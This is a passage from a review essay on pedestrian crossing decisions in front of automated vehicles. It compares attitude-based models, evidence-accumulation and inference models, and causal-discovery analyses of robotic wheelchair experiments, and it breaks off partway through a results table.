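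The 212 respondents, mostly in the United States, watched a two-minute introduction to fully automated vehicles and then rated statements on a five-point scale. Motamedi and colleagues analysed the answers with structural equation modelling. In this method, researchers infer each trait (a "latent variable"), such as trust, from several related questions. They then draw arrows between the traits and estimate the strength of each arrow. An arrow of 0.5 means that a difference of one standard deviation in the first trait goes with a difference of half a standard deviation in the second, with the other influences on the second held constant.

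Attitude had the strongest link with intention to cross, at 0.65, followed by perceived control at 0.24 and social information at 0.12. The table lists the path coefficients for the factors that influence those three. The last column gives each factor's total effect on intention, calculated by multiplying the coefficients along each path and adding the products.

| | To attitude | To perceived control | To social information | Combined effect on intention |
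|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.54 | 0.36 | −0.03* | 0.43 |
| Trust | 0.21 | 0.05* | 0.21* | 0.17 |
| Compatibility | 0.10* | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Understanding | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.05* | 0.13 |

*Not statistically significant.

Understanding has the smallest separate effect, as the CDB model would predict even though it begins with understanding. The diagram has no arrows between understanding, trust and safety, so if understanding an AV makes people feel safe, and feeling safe makes them willing to cross, the effect is attributed to safety. "Understanding" also meant something different here, because respondents rated how well they thought they could understand such vehicles in general, with no vehicle in front of them to interpret.

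The questions also do not separate the traits well. A trait should share more of its variation with its own questions than with a different trait. Trust shared 71% with safety and 69%, on average, with its own questions, while understanding shared 65% with safety and 62% with its own questions. Motamedi and colleagues judged the traits distinct enough, but by the test they cite, neither trust nor understanding is distinct from safety. The ranking of safety, trust and understanding therefore deserves little weight, although the finding that all three go together with willingness to cross is probably sound.

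Larger surveys also link trust to willingness to cross. In *Predicting pedestrians' intention to cross the road in front of automated vehicles* (2022), Zhao and colleagues found that trust and the components of planned behaviour predicted intention to cross, and that in some risky scenarios people were more willing to cross in front of an AV than a human-driven car. Ye, Che and colleagues report in *Wait or cross?* (2026) that the 493 Australians in that survey also trusted AVs more than human-driven cars and saw less risk in them. They also describe a 2024 survey by Feng and colleagues, in which 589 people in China watched videos of AVs. Those with more trust were more willing to cross, and those who perceived more risk were more cautious.

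The Australians preferred AVs, whereas people in British Columbia were slightly biased against them, so prior attitudes don't always affect responses in the same direction. The difference could reflect the country, the year, or whether people imagined a vehicle or watched one.

None of these surveys establishes that trust comes first, because someone who has just said they would cross may well go on to say that they trust the vehicle. Trust also depends on what people are asked to imagine. *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles* (Bonneviot, Coeugnet and Brangier, 2023), an online survey of 731 people, found that stated trust rose when people imagined displays on the vehicle or signalling poles along the road.

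### From intentions to steps

An intention stated in a survey may not predict whether someone actually crosses the road, because respondents risk nothing by saying they would cross and can think about it for as long as they like. Motamedi and colleagues left actual behaviour out of their model because fully automated vehicles were not yet widespread. Research on other kinds of behaviour suggests that this omission matters a lot. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments in 2006 and found that a medium-to-large change in intention led to only a small-to-medium change in behaviour.

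Pedestrians, too, may feel uneasy about automated vehicles without changing how they behave. Vlakveld and colleagues describe a 2018 field trial in which pedestrians felt somewhat less secure when an apparently driverless car approached, but accepted the same gaps in traffic as with an ordinary car. They attribute this to crossing being a daily routine, which people carry out in the usual way even when they feel uneasy. If so, attitudes may matter little in routine crossings and more in unfamiliar ones. The trial is weak evidence, though. Gill and colleagues point out that it had 24 participants, all young university students, and that only 40% reported telling the two kinds of vehicle apart.

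In a 2019 virtual reality experiment in Delft, summarised by Ye and colleagues, participants who recognised the vehicle as automated reported more trust but were less inclined to cross in front of it. This result is harder for attitude models to explain. Perhaps participants trusted the technology but did not know what this particular vehicle would do.

### Trust, risk and a line of trucks

Ye and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour by recording when people chose to cross. Their 603 participants in China first answered questions about their habits as pedestrians, their knowledge of trucks and automated driving, and their trust in both. They then watched a virtual scene from the kerb as nine automated trucks drove past at 20 km/h, with gaps that grew from 2 to 9 seconds. Participants pressed a button at the last moment they felt safe to cross, and on average they accepted a gap of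 5.35 seconds. Afterwards they rated how risky the crossing was.

Trust had no significant direct link with the accepted gap. People who trusted automated trucks more saw slightly less risk (path coefficient −0.17), and people who saw less risk accepted shorter gaps (0.49). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect effect of −0.08. Since accepted gaps had a standard deviation of 1.43 seconds, a person one standard deviation more trusting than average would accept a gap about 0.12 seconds shorter.

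Habits mattered more than trust. The same calculation gives a gap about 0.6 seconds longer for people who usually behave considerately towards other road users, partly because they saw more risk and partly for reasons the model does not capture. People who often broke traffic rules accepted shorter gaps, regardless of the risk they reported. These results support the broad claim that pedestrians' existing dispositions affect how they cross, although trust had only a minor effect here.

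Ye and colleagues assumed that perceived risk influences the accepted gap, but participants rated the risk after choosing the gap. Someone who let five trucks pass might conclude from their own caution that crossing was dangerous. The statistics would look much the same if the choice influenced the perceived risk instead. Because the gaps always grew, someone who was simply slow to press the button would also end up with a longer one.

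Their model also puts knowledge of automated driving before trust in automated trucks. The effects of knowledge on that trust were among the strongest they found, at 0.37 directly and another 0.27 through trust in automated driving generally. Ye and colleagues assumed that direction and did not test the reverse. If they are right, understanding does come before trust, but as lasting knowledge that someone may have acquired years earlier. The trucks never slowed down, so participants had no change of intention to detect. The experiment therefore can't show whether understanding a vehicle's behaviour in the moment would have outweighed the trust people started with.

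### When the encounter changes trust

If trust mostly forms before the encounter, the way a vehicle drives should not change it much. Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues (2019) tested something close to this in *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*. Thirty people, 28 of them students, wore a virtual reality headset and walked on a treadmill that let them move in any direction. They carried balls across a two-lane street, a task that disguised the researchers' interest in how they crossed. Driverless cars approached at 56 km/h in a defensive, normal or aggressive style, at a crosswalk with or without a traffic signal. Defensive cars began reacting to a pedestrian from 50 metres away and aggressive ones from 10 metres. Every participant experienced all six combinations of driving style and signal, and rated their trust after each.

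Jayaraman and colleagues conclude that aggressive driving reduces trust and that a traffic signal weakens this effect. The signal result is convincing because they controlled whether there was a signal, and trust was clearly higher when there was one. At least some trust therefore depends on the situation.

The result for driving style is weaker than it sounds. Trust fell as participants' own ratings of the cars' aggressiveness rose (a correlation of −0.47), but it had almost no correlation with the style the researchers had assigned (−0.08). Participants did notice the styles, giving them average aggressiveness ratings of 2.7, 3.4 and 4.2 on a seven-point scale. But each participant rated trust and aggressiveness at the same time, and someone who already distrusts AVs may see ordinary braking as aggressive, as an attitude model would predict.

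There is a hint of this in the data. Before the experiment, participants answered questions about their general tendency to trust, and those with a stronger tendency rated the cars as less aggressive (correlation −0.31). This correlation seems to treat each person's six ratings as if they came from six people, so it is less certain than it appears. In the full analysis, the tendency to trust had no significant effect on trust in the cars. But that analysis held rated aggressiveness constant, so it would have missed any effect that came from changing how aggressive the cars seemed.

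In conditions where average trust was higher, participants also crossed closer to the cars and spent more time jaywalking. They waited longer on average in those conditions, which Jayaraman and colleagues attributed to people feeling less hurried. A simpler explanation is that people trusted the cars more where there was a signal, and had to wait for it to change. Jayaraman and colleagues modelled trust as influencing behaviour and did not test whether behaviour influenced trust.

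### Feeling before understanding

Some psychologists have gone further, arguing that feeling comes before judgement and steers it. Robert Zajonc claimed in 1980 that people can like or dislike something before they know what it is. In an experiment with William Kunst-Wilson, he flashed irregular shapes for a thousandth of a second. Participants later couldn't tell which shapes they had seen, but 60% of the time they said they liked those shapes better than new ones.

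George Loewenstein and colleagues applied a similar idea to danger in 2001, under the name "risk as feelings". Fear depends on how vivid and immediate a threat is, even when these don't change how likely harm is. When people's fear conflicts with their calculation of the risk, they often act on the fear. A pedestrian might be sure that an AV will stop and still be unable to step in front of it when the driver's seat is empty. According to Paul Slovic's "affect heuristic", people's estimates of a technology's risks also depend on their general feeling about it. In one experiment by Slovic's group, people who read that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits then judged it less risky, although they had learned nothing new about the risks.

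In the classic reply to Zajonc, Richard Lazarus argued that an emotion always requires some appraisal of what an event means for a person's wellbeing, because people don't fear something unless they register it as a threat. He allowed that this appraisal could be instant and unconscious, so part of the dispute is about what counts as thinking.

Lazarus's reply doesn't justify the order in the CDB model, though. Registering that something large is approaching is an appraisal in his sense, but it requires only perception and a crude expectation of being hit, not an understanding of whether the vehicle will give way. A pedestrian could therefore be afraid before working that out, which is consistent with both Zajonc's and Lazarus's views. To allow for this, the CDB model would need a direct path from perception to perceived risk.

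No published experiment with AVs seems to have tested this view directly by changing how people feel without also giving them safety information. Gill and colleagues came closest by asking participants, before showing the clips, how anxious or enthusiastic they were about self-driving vehicles. Enthusiastic people rated the supposedly self-driving cars more favourably, but the correlation was only about 0.1, though errors in the individual scores probably make it look weaker than it is. Men were more enthusiastic than other participants but judged the self-driving cars more harshly, so enthusiasm for the technology doesn't always lead to a favourable judgement of a particular crossing.

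In the experiment by Vlakveld and colleagues, the positive video stressed road safety, which gave viewers a good reason to expect the car to slow down, whatever they felt. A better test would use a video that gives no such reason because it praises AVs only for offering cheap taxis or helping blind people to travel. If its viewers still expected the car to slow down more often, feeling would have influenced their prediction.

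## Models in which crossing follows from visual evidence and estimates of the vehicle's behaviour

A model may be able to explain when people cross without including their feelings. A pedestrian at the kerb has to judge how soon the AV will arrive, whether it is giving way and whether going now is worth it. A computer could make these judgements without fear or trust. If a model based only on these judgements reproduces when people step out, when they hesitate and which mistakes they make, adding a separate stage for feelings explains little more. People might still be afraid, but their fear would be a by-product of the decision.

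Accumulation models and inference models both rely on the idea that crossing follows from visual evidence and estimates of the vehicle's behaviour. Accumulation models describe how a decision develops over time, and inference models describe what the pedestrian works out about the vehicle. The most ambitious model so far combines the two.

### How evidence builds up

Accumulation models come from laboratory psychology, where they explain how long people take over simple choices, such as whether a string of letters is a word. The best known is the drift–diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. Its equation is:

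*dD = v dt + σ dW*

*D* is the evidence for crossing the pedestrian has gathered so far. It starts at zero, and the pedestrian steps out when *D* reaches a threshold. *dD* is the change in *D* over a very short time, *dt*. The drift, *v*, is the average rate at which evidence builds up (not the vehicle's speed). A positive drift moves the evidence towards the threshold and a negative one moves it away.

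The last term is noise. *dW* is a random amount that is as likely to be negative as positive, and σ determines how large it tends to be. Because these random amounts partly cancel out, four seconds of noise typically add up to only twice as much as one second. Because of the noise, the same person can step out at different moments when facing the same car twice.

The drift is usually constant in tasks that use letter strings, because the letters don't change while someone looks at them, whereas an approaching car does change. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply accumulation models to drivers and pedestrians. Nearly all of them let the drift vary as the situation develops.

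In the 30-metre example, the AV's time to arrival (its distance divided by its current speed) starts at 3.6 seconds. If the AV keeps its speed, this falls by one second every second. If it brakes steadily to stop at the crossing, it falls by only half a second every second from the start of braking until the car stops. After one second, the braking AV would be almost level with one that kept its speed, but their times to arrival would be falling at very different rates. A pedestrian who could perceive that rate would have an early clue, though perceiving it takes some time.

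The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the drift is 0.5 × (time to arrival − 4) + 2 × (rate of change of time to arrival + 1), and the threshold is 1. The first part is positive only when the car is more than four seconds away. The second part is zero for a car that keeps its speed, whose rate of change is −1, and 1 for the braking car, whose rate is −0.5. Flashing headlights add another 0.5. Without noise, the evidence builds up like this:

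| Seconds from now | AV keeps its speed | AV brakes | AV brakes and flashes its headlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.16 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| 1 | −0.45 | 0.68 | Past the threshold |
| 1.5 | −0.86 | 0.92 | |
| 2 | −1.40 | Past the threshold | |

The pedestrian steps out after 1.7 seconds if the AV brakes, after 0.8 seconds if it also flashes its headlights, and not at all if it keeps its speed. With noise (σ = 0.5), at least a quarter of pedestrians would step out within a second of the AV starting to brake, even if it didn't flash its headlights. Fewer than 2% would step out in that time if it kept its speed.

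Such a model can also include prior attitudes. A pedestrian who trusts AVs could start closer to the threshold or have a lower threshold. Bontje and colleagues point out that these are equivalent in a model with a single threshold, because only the distance between start and threshold affects the timing. So an accumulation model can represent the effect of trust, hurry or boldness, but we can't tell from crossing times alone which of them is responsible.

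### Braking, headlights and looming

In 2022 Jami Pekkanen and colleagues fitted models of this kind to crossing experiments from the University of Leeds. Participants in a virtual street turned their heads to look for traffic and decided when to cross in front of a car that either kept its speed or braked to a stop, in some cases also flashing its headlights as it yielded. According to Bontje and colleagues' summary, time to arrival alone did not explain when people crossed. Distance and the rate of change of time to arrival also contributed to the drift, and the headlight signal added a fixed amount to the evidence. Tzigieras (2025), in *Cognitive Mechanisms of Behaviour Estimation*, adds that the model could account for late crossings because it included the rate of change. People who wait therefore seem to respond to something like braking as well as to the size of the gap.

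In this model, braking and headlight flashes raise the evidence for crossing, but the model doesn't explain why a flash should raise it. Drivers also flash their headlights to warn people to stay where they are, and for someone who read the signal that way, the flash should lower the evidence. The size of the increase comes from fitting the model to people who mostly took the flash as an invitation, so it reflects their understanding of the signal without representing it separately. A fixed increase also implies that a signal helps just as much when the car's motion contradicts it, which is doubtful.

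Pedestrians also have to infer distance, speed and arrival time from the car's image, which expands as the car approaches, an effect called looming. If the AV in the example is 1.8 metres wide, its image grows by about 0.95 degrees per second when it is 30 metres away. The image of a similar car 50 metres away at 50 km/h grows by only 0.57 degrees per second, although both would arrive in 3.6 seconds. This could be why people feel safer crossing in front of the faster car.

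Kai Tian built a model of crossing decisions around visual cues like this one. According to Tzigieras, Tian's research suggests that looming affects which gaps people accept, possibly by creating a sense of collision threat. If so, this would be a problem for any account that leaves out feelings. It would also conflict with the order of the CDB model, because the sense of threat would come directly from the expanding image, before the pedestrian had understood whether the car was giving way.

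Pedestrians must use cues other than looming. After two seconds of braking, the AV's image is growing by about 2.5 degrees per second, more than two and a half times as fast as at the start. A pedestrian who responded only to looming would become less and less willing to cross while the car was braking for them.

### Accumulation or a simple threshold?

In the alternative to accumulation models, pedestrians step out as soon as what they see at that moment meets a fixed threshold, without adding up evidence over time. Bontje and colleagues found seven publications that compare the two. Five support accumulation, one reports a partial improvement with it, and one supports the threshold.

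The five publications that favour accumulation are all about drivers braking or steering. Only one of the seven, by Tian and colleagues (2025), is about pedestrians, and it favours the threshold model, which matched the data in more conditions. The accumulation model was at a disadvantage because Tian and colleagues reused settings from earlier research without refitting them. Still, the claim that pedestrians in particular accumulate evidence is less secure than it appears from the overall count.

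Accumulation models also don't consistently outperform other kinds of models. In Tian and colleagues' comparison, a neural network reproduced crossing decisions about as well, and in a study of drivers, an ordinary regression better predicted when they braked. Researchers also disagree on the details of accumulation models. Some models lower the threshold as the chance to act runs out, to represent growing urgency. Bontje and colleagues report that this improved the fit in one pedestrian study but made no difference in some similar tasks with drivers. In an online experiment with 130 participants, Theisen and colleagues found that people needed the least evidence at intermediate times to arrival, a pattern that a steadily falling threshold can't produce.

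A model with many adjustable parameters can fit existing data well and still be wrong, so the best test is whether it predicts data that weren't used to fit it. Bontje and colleagues found such a test, in any form, in only 10 of the 28 publications they reviewed. Of the six publications on pedestrians' crossing decisions, only the one by Pekkanen and colleagues included such a test, and it re-estimated two parameters for the new data. Half of the 28 publications fitted a single set of parameter values to everyone's pooled data, and those values may not describe any individual well. The research also comes from a small group of researchers, and 23 of the publications share at least one author with the review.

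### Predicting what the other road user will do

In the drift–diffusion model, evidence for crossing is a number that rises and falls. In *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration*, Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried to explain where that number comes from. They started with five known behaviours of drivers and pedestrians and added components to a model until it reproduced all five.

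| Behaviour | What happens |
|---|---|
| Priority assertion | A driver who isn't going to give way speeds up |
| Short-stopping | A yielding driver brakes harder than necessary and stops early, which encourages the pedestrian to cross |
| Yield acceptance hesitation | A pedestrian slows down before crossing in front of a car that is giving way |
| Gap acceptance hesitation | A pedestrian slows down before crossing in front of a car that is not giving way |
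| Early yield acceptance | A pedestrian starts to cross before a yielding car has fully stopped |

The finished model has four main parts. In the first, perception, the pedestrian sees where the car is, but with some error. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, combines these observations into a running estimate of the car's position and speed. At each moment, the model picks a position and speed at random from those that are plausible given what the pedestrian has seen, rather than using the single best estimate.

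In the second part, the pedestrian estimates how likely the car is to let them go first. Markkula and colleagues tried two methods for this estimate. The pedestrian can watch how the car moves, or work out what would be best for the driver, including how the driver would respond if the pedestrian stepped out. The simplest version that reproduced all five behaviours needed only the second method.

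The third part puts a value on each possible action. Making progress counts in an action's favour, while effort and discomfort count against it. Since the pedestrian doesn't know what the car will do, the value of an action is an average over the possibilities:

*value of crossing = (chance that the car yields × value if it yields) + (chance that it doesn't × value if it doesn't)*

Suppose, for illustration, that waiting is worth 0, crossing in front of a yielding car is worth 0.25, and crossing in front of a car that doesn't yield is worth −1. Crossing is then the better choice if the chance of yielding is above 80%. For someone who is late, crossing in front of a yielding car might be worth 0.5, which would lower the threshold to about 67%.

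The final part is accumulation. Noisy perception makes the values fluctuate, so the pedestrian averages them over time, with older values gradually counting for less. The pedestrian switches to another action only when its averaged value is clearly higher than that of the current action.

### Which simpler versions failed

The most basic version looked only half a second ahead and did not estimate the other person's intentions. It produced two of the five behaviours: hesitation in front of a yielding car, and crossing before the car had stopped. When Markkula and colleagues added estimates of the other person's intentions, some versions produced hesitation in front of cars that were not giving way, but none of the simulated drivers asserted priority or stopped short.

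Stopping short helps a driver only because the pedestrian then crosses sooner, which lets the driver get going again sooner. The simulated drivers looked only half a second ahead, so they couldn't foresee this benefit and braked no harder than necessary. When Markkula and colleagues let both drivers and pedestrians consider the longer-term value of going first or second, the simulated drivers began to stop short. They also sped up to assert priority, although less than real drivers do.

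In the versions with this longer view, the simulated pedestrians no longer hesitated in front of cars that were not giving way. Markkula and colleagues restored the hesitation by adding noise to what the pedestrians saw, which mostly made them slow down. When the noise was added directly to the values instead, pedestrians sped up as often as they slowed down.

If the AV in the 30-metre example doesn't yield, it will arrive in 3.6 seconds, and crossing the lane takes 2.3. When the pedestrian's estimate of the arrival time is typically off by one second, there is about a 10% chance that the AV will arrive before the pedestrian has crossed, and with the values above, crossing is worth 0.13. When the estimate is typically off by two seconds, the chance rises to 26% and the value drops to −0.07, so waiting is better. Errors in either direction are equally likely, but an AV that arrives too early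 can hit the pedestrian, while a later arrival brings no extra benefit. A pedestrian who sees less clearly is therefore more cautious, even without fear.

The strongest argument for the inference models is that they explain hesitation, the behaviour that most seems to involve a feeling, by poor eyesight and unequal consequences alone.

### Testing the full model

Markkula and colleagues compared the model's behaviour with the results of two experiments. In the first, 60 people in a walk-in virtual reality simulator decided whether and when to cross between approaching vehicles, in 7,200 trials. When a vehicle gave way, crossing times had two peaks, because some people crossed early and others waited until the vehicle had almost stopped. Only versions of the model that included both the tracking of noisy glimpses and accumulation reproduced the two peaks.

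In the second experiment, 32 driver–pedestrian pairs had a total of 1,280 encounters in linked simulators. The researchers varied whether there was a zebra crossing and how far away the car was when the pedestrian reached the kerb. The model predicted well how these affected who went first, although Markkula and colleagues had not adjusted it to fit the results. This is a better test than the first experiment, which they had used to choose between versions of the model. But it is still fairly coarse, because many different models might get the order of passing right.

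Markkula and colleagues acknowledge that, under some settings, the model's simulated road users stop and never start moving again. They excluded settings that tended to cause this before making their predictions. They also accept that people might reach the same behaviour through simple rules of thumb, without calculating values or reasoning about anyone's intentions. The second experiment also involved human drivers. The model assumes that the pedestrian can work out what would benefit the other party, and it's not obvious that people think of an AV as wanting to reach its destination quickly.

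### What people believe about an approaching car

The model includes beliefs about whether the car will yield, but Markkula and colleagues tested it only against people's behaviour. Tzigieras measured the beliefs. Thirty adults stood in the Leeds simulator and watched a car with no visible driver approach at 25, 40 or 55 km/h, starting three or six seconds away. The car kept its speed, braked steadily to a stop, or kept its speed and then braked. The 18 combinations of speed, starting time and manoeuvre were each cut off at four points, giving 72 clips. After each clip, participants said whether the car was stopping for them or passing, and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. Tzigieras combined the two answers into a belief score from 0% (fully confident the car was passing) to 100% (fully confident it was stopping).

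Pedestrians may start out unsure whether a car will stop and then respond to its braking. A model can represent this with Bayes' rule, which updates the belief that the car is stopping according to how much more likely each observation is if the car is stopping than if it isn't. For instance, if what a pedestrian sees at each glimpse is 1.5 times as likely when the car is stopping, a belief that starts at 50% rises to 60%, 69%, 77% and then 84%. With the illustrative values given earlier, an ordinary pedestrian would cross after the fourth glimpse and one who is running late would cross after the second.

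Tzigieras found that participants had expectations about whether a car would stop before there was any braking to see. They believed more strongly that it was stopping if it was slow or far away, and tended to believe that a car travelling at a constant 25 km/h was stopping for them when it was six seconds away. A model based only on signs of braking can't explain these beliefs, because a car that isn't braking gives it the same input at any speed.

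A second model assumes that people predict what a vehicle will do by considering what would be best for its driver. Driving on is attractive, braking is unpleasant, especially if it is hard, and politeness brings a small reward. In the 30-metre example, the AV needs to brake at about 1.2 m/s² to stop at the crossing. If it keeps its speed for two seconds, it will need 2.6 m/s², and after three seconds 6.9 m/s². The pedestrian can then conclude that the AV probably won't stop, because stopping would require such hard braking. The model is weak when the car has almost stopped. Stopping and driving on then have about the same value for the driver, so the model can't predict that the car is about to stop.

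The third model combines the other two. The table shows each model's typical error in predicting average belief, in percentage points. The second experiment had 30 participants, slightly different speeds and two new ways of driving. Its figures are for models with the settings from the first experiment.

| Model | Adjustable settings | Error, first experiment | Error, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
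| Signs of braking only | 7 | 15 | 19 |
| Value to the driver only | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Both | 12 | 5 | 9 |

The errors in the second column are impressively low for predictions of new situations. However, most of the improvement comes from reasoning about the driver. The combined model has seven more settings than the driver-only model but predicts only slightly better overall, and it did worse when the car slowed early and then drove on without stopping.

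These results support part of the CDB model. People form a view of what the vehicle is doing as it approaches, and Tzigieras compares this belief to both comprehension and projection in Endsley's theory. A single number represents both stages, which suggests that "what does it intend?" and "what will it do next?" may not be separate questions for a pedestrian facing a car that will either stop or not. The results also support a role for attitude models, because the beliefs depended on expectations that people had before they saw any braking. When Tzigieras refitted the combined model to the second experiment, the built-in bias towards "stopping" was smaller. More of the clips in that experiment showed cars that weren't stopping, so participants may have adjusted their expectations during the session, although the two experiments also had different participants.

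The experiment can't show that people use these beliefs when they cross, because participants had to give a view on every clip, whether or not they would have formed one on the street. The same 30 people had earlier decided whether to cross during the same approaches, and Tian and colleagues (2023) compared the two sets of answers. When the car was close and yielding, people crossed more in the situations where they believed that it was stopping, as both inference models and the CDB model would predict. When the gap was large, the relationship reversed. Tian and colleagues concluded that people use two strategies, crossing early if there is enough room or late if they can see that the car is giving way.

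The early crossers are a problem for the CDB model's fixed order, because someone with enough room to cross doesn't need to know what the vehicle intends. The two strategies match the two peaks in Markkula and colleagues' crossing times, and the CDB model may describe the second peak well but barely describe the first.

### Crossing as the best choice under limited vision

Inference models tend to accumulate parts, and each new part makes it easier to fit the data. By contrast, *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, 2026) specifies pedestrians' goals and the limits of their vision rather than how they decide. It then finds the best way to cross within those limits using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions many times and learns which bring the most reward.

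The resulting behaviour depends on both the car's time to arrival and its speed, as it does in people. People tend to accept a shorter time gap when the car is faster, which Wang interprets as a sensible adaptation to uncertain vision rather than a mistake. People may do this because they judge distance more reliably than speed. Distant cars usually take longer to arrive, so relying on distance would work well on average, even though it leads to errors with fast cars.

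Wang also tried adding an aversion to looming, the closest thing in the model to fear of an approaching object. On its own, it did not change the share of gaps that simulated pedestrians accepted compared with the basic model. Markkula and colleagues had also tested a penalty for looming and found that it wasn't crucial. So far, nothing resembling fear has been necessary in the models. But most of the evidence comes from virtual streets where nothing could hit the participants, and a model without fear is bound to do well if they had little to be afraid of.

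In later studies, Wang added the effort of walking, which produced a human-like trade-off between saving time and energy. Wang also let simulated drivers and pedestrians learn together. The pairs learned to yield to each other and adjust their speed smoothly, and their behaviour closely resembled recordings of real traffic.

The most practical use of this research is in testing AVs. Developers test driving software in simulators such as CARLA, where pedestrians usually follow simple rules. Wang replaced CARLA's rule-based pedestrian with a more human-like one, based on Markkula and colleagues' framework rather than the reinforcement learning models. The new pedestrian accepted gaps more realistically, and the AV braked more smoothly. Wang then searched for situations in which the two came into conflict and used them to tune the AV's braking, which made the simulated encounters safer and more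 efficient. Companies already use related models of drivers. Waymo, for example, assesses its driving system against a reference model of how people avoid collisions, according to Bontje and colleagues. These uses only require the simulated person to move as a real one would, whether or not it feels anything.

### Risk and hesitation by other names?

Inference models might include feelings under another name. With the illustrative values given earlier, a pedestrian should cross when there is less than a 20% chance that the car won't yield. If perceived risk is the chance that the car won't yield and target risk is 20%, this is the same rule as in the CDB model. Being late raises the limit to 33% in the inference model and raises target risk in the CDB model. An experiment that put people in a hurry would therefore test both models but couldn't distinguish between them.

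These models also have equivalents of hesitation. In an accumulation model it is the time evidence takes to reach the threshold, and in Markkula and colleagues' model it is slowing down because crossing doesn't yet look clearly worthwhile. Someone who answered the CDB questionnaire after either experience would probably agree they had felt hesitant.

Inference models and models that include fear make different predictions only if fear can change what people do when their expectations and the stakes stay the same. A clear case would be a pedestrian who is sure that an AV will stop but can't bring herself to walk in front of an empty driver's seat. An inference model could still explain her behaviour. If being hit counts as ten times worse than before, she needs to be about 98% sure that the AV will yield, and she may be only 95% sure. To rule this out, researchers would have to estimate how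 much each person minds the risk from their crossings in front of ordinary cars, then use that estimate to predict what the same person does when the seat is empty. If people held back more than their earlier choices and stated beliefs implied, expected value alone would not explain their behaviour.

Bontje and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Ma and colleagues, who recorded electrical brain activity from the scalp while people made crossing decisions. The recordings fitted a build-up of the expected value of crossing better than one based on time to arrival. This supports the idea that pedestrians weigh up what they stand to gain or lose, but it doesn't show whether fear affects that judgement.

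A more direct test would change fear without changing the car. Half of the participants could hear something alarming and unrelated to traffic just before the approach began. If they waited longer than the others but gave the same estimates of when the car would arrive and how likely it was to stop, fear would have had an effect separate from those estimates. Skin conductance, which rises with arousal, could show whether fear increases before people decide or only once they are about to act, but it lags by a second or more and would suit only slow approaches. Neither side has collected the necessary data yet. Liu and colleagues asked about danger only after the crossing. Tzigieras interrupted the approach at four points to ask what people believed, and could have found out how safe they felt by adding one question.

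## Tests of the proposed order by causal discovery

Liu and colleagues gave their questionnaire after each crossing, so they had to infer the order of understanding and feeling statistically. In two studies with a robotic wheelchair, they analysed the answers with DirectLiNGAM, a causal discovery method that uses the shape of the data's distribution to estimate which variables influence which. These studies are the most direct test so far of the order the CDB model proposes.

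### How DirectLiNGAM puts variables in order

A correlation has no direction. If people who understand a vehicle also trust it, the correlation is the same whether understanding produces trust or trust produces understanding. Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues (2011), in *DirectLiNGAM*, get around this by using information that a correlation leaves out. They assume that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an error, which stands for everything else that affects it:

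*trust = b × understanding + error*

Suppose half of the participants score one point above average on understanding (+1) and half score one point below (−1). Trust equals understanding plus an unrelated influence that is also +1 or −1, so trust is −2, 0 or 2. If we predict trust from understanding with a straight line, the error is the unrelated influence, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the person's understanding.

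If we predict understanding from trust instead, the best line has a slope of one half. The prediction is right when trust is 2 or −2 and wrong by one point when trust is 0, so the size of the error depends on trust. The error is independent of the predictor only when we predict trust from understanding, which identifies understanding as the cause.

This works only because the scores don't follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). If they did, the errors would be independent whichever variable was treated as the cause, and it would be impossible to identify the cause from the data. LiNGAM stands for "linear non-Gaussian acyclic model".

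With more than two variables, DirectLiNGAM uses each one to predict all the others and puts first the variable most nearly independent of the resulting errors. It then subtracts that variable's influence from the rest and repeats the search. Once the order is complete, an ordinary regression estimates the strength of each arrow, or direct effect. The total effect also includes the indirect paths. In an example from Shimizu and colleagues, one variable lowers another directly by 1.5 but also raises it by 1.2 (1.5 × 0.8) through a third, so its total effect is −0.3.

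The method assumes linear effects, no loops, and continuous, non-Gaussian, independent errors. Independent errors rule out hidden common causes, which are variables outside the graph that affect two or more variables in it. The +1 or −1 in the example could be a message on the vehicle that determines how well people understand the vehicle and separately raises or lowers their trust. The scores would be the same as before, so DirectLiNGAM would again identify understanding as a cause of trust. But improving people's understanding in some other way would not raise their trust.

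Hidden causes can make DirectLiNGAM much less accurate. Tashiro, Shimizu and colleagues (2013), in *ParceLiNGAM*, tested it on simulated data with hidden causes. With 10 variables and 500 observations, about the size of the larger wheelchair study, it got 59% of pairwise orders correct, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better with 5 variables (82%) and with 15 (78%), so accuracy depends heavily on the particular network. Suzuki (2026), in *Bayesian ICA for Causal Discovery*, points out that DirectLiNGAM does not revise earlier choices, so an early mistake can affect everything after it.

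### The wheelchair experiments

In both studies, a participant and an empty robotic wheelchair set off at the same moment towards a mock crossing in a 10-by-10-metre room. A board hid the wheelchair until the participant had started walking. The wheelchair sped up to about 1.6 m/s, a brisk walking pace, then braked and stopped at the crossing. It always moved in the same way, but its screen and loudspeaker gave one of four messages:

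- **None.**
- **Early:** "I will stop", when the wheelchair reached full speed, 3.25 metres from the stop line.
- **Synchronous:** "I will stop", when it began to brake, 1.5 metres from the line.
- **Late:** "I stopped", once it had stopped. This message stayed on until the participant had crossed.

If the wheelchair sped up and braked steadily, these messages came about 1.8, 2.8 and 4.6 seconds after it set off.

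Participants had never met such a vehicle, so everyone began with three trials without a message. They then did three trials with each message, in one of six orders. In the larger study, the wheelchair also drove through once without stopping before each set of three, to remind participants that it might not yield. Liu and colleagues excluded these non-stop trials from the analysis. They also told participants, falsely, that whether the wheelchair yielded depended on their distance and speed.

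After each trial, participants answered the six CDB questions. A camera recorded their CIT (here, the time from seeing the wheelchair to stepping into the crossing), their crossing time, and the time they took to reach the exit. Liu, Li and colleagues, in *Causal Discovery from Psychological States to Walking Behaviors for Pedestrians*, analysed 216 trials from 18 people. The 2025 study analysed 504 trials from 42 people, with these averages:

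| | No message | Early | Synchronous | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand (1–5) | 3.28 | 4.57 | 4.43 | 3.59 |
| Easy to predict | 3.30 | 4.44 | 4.29 | 3.54 |
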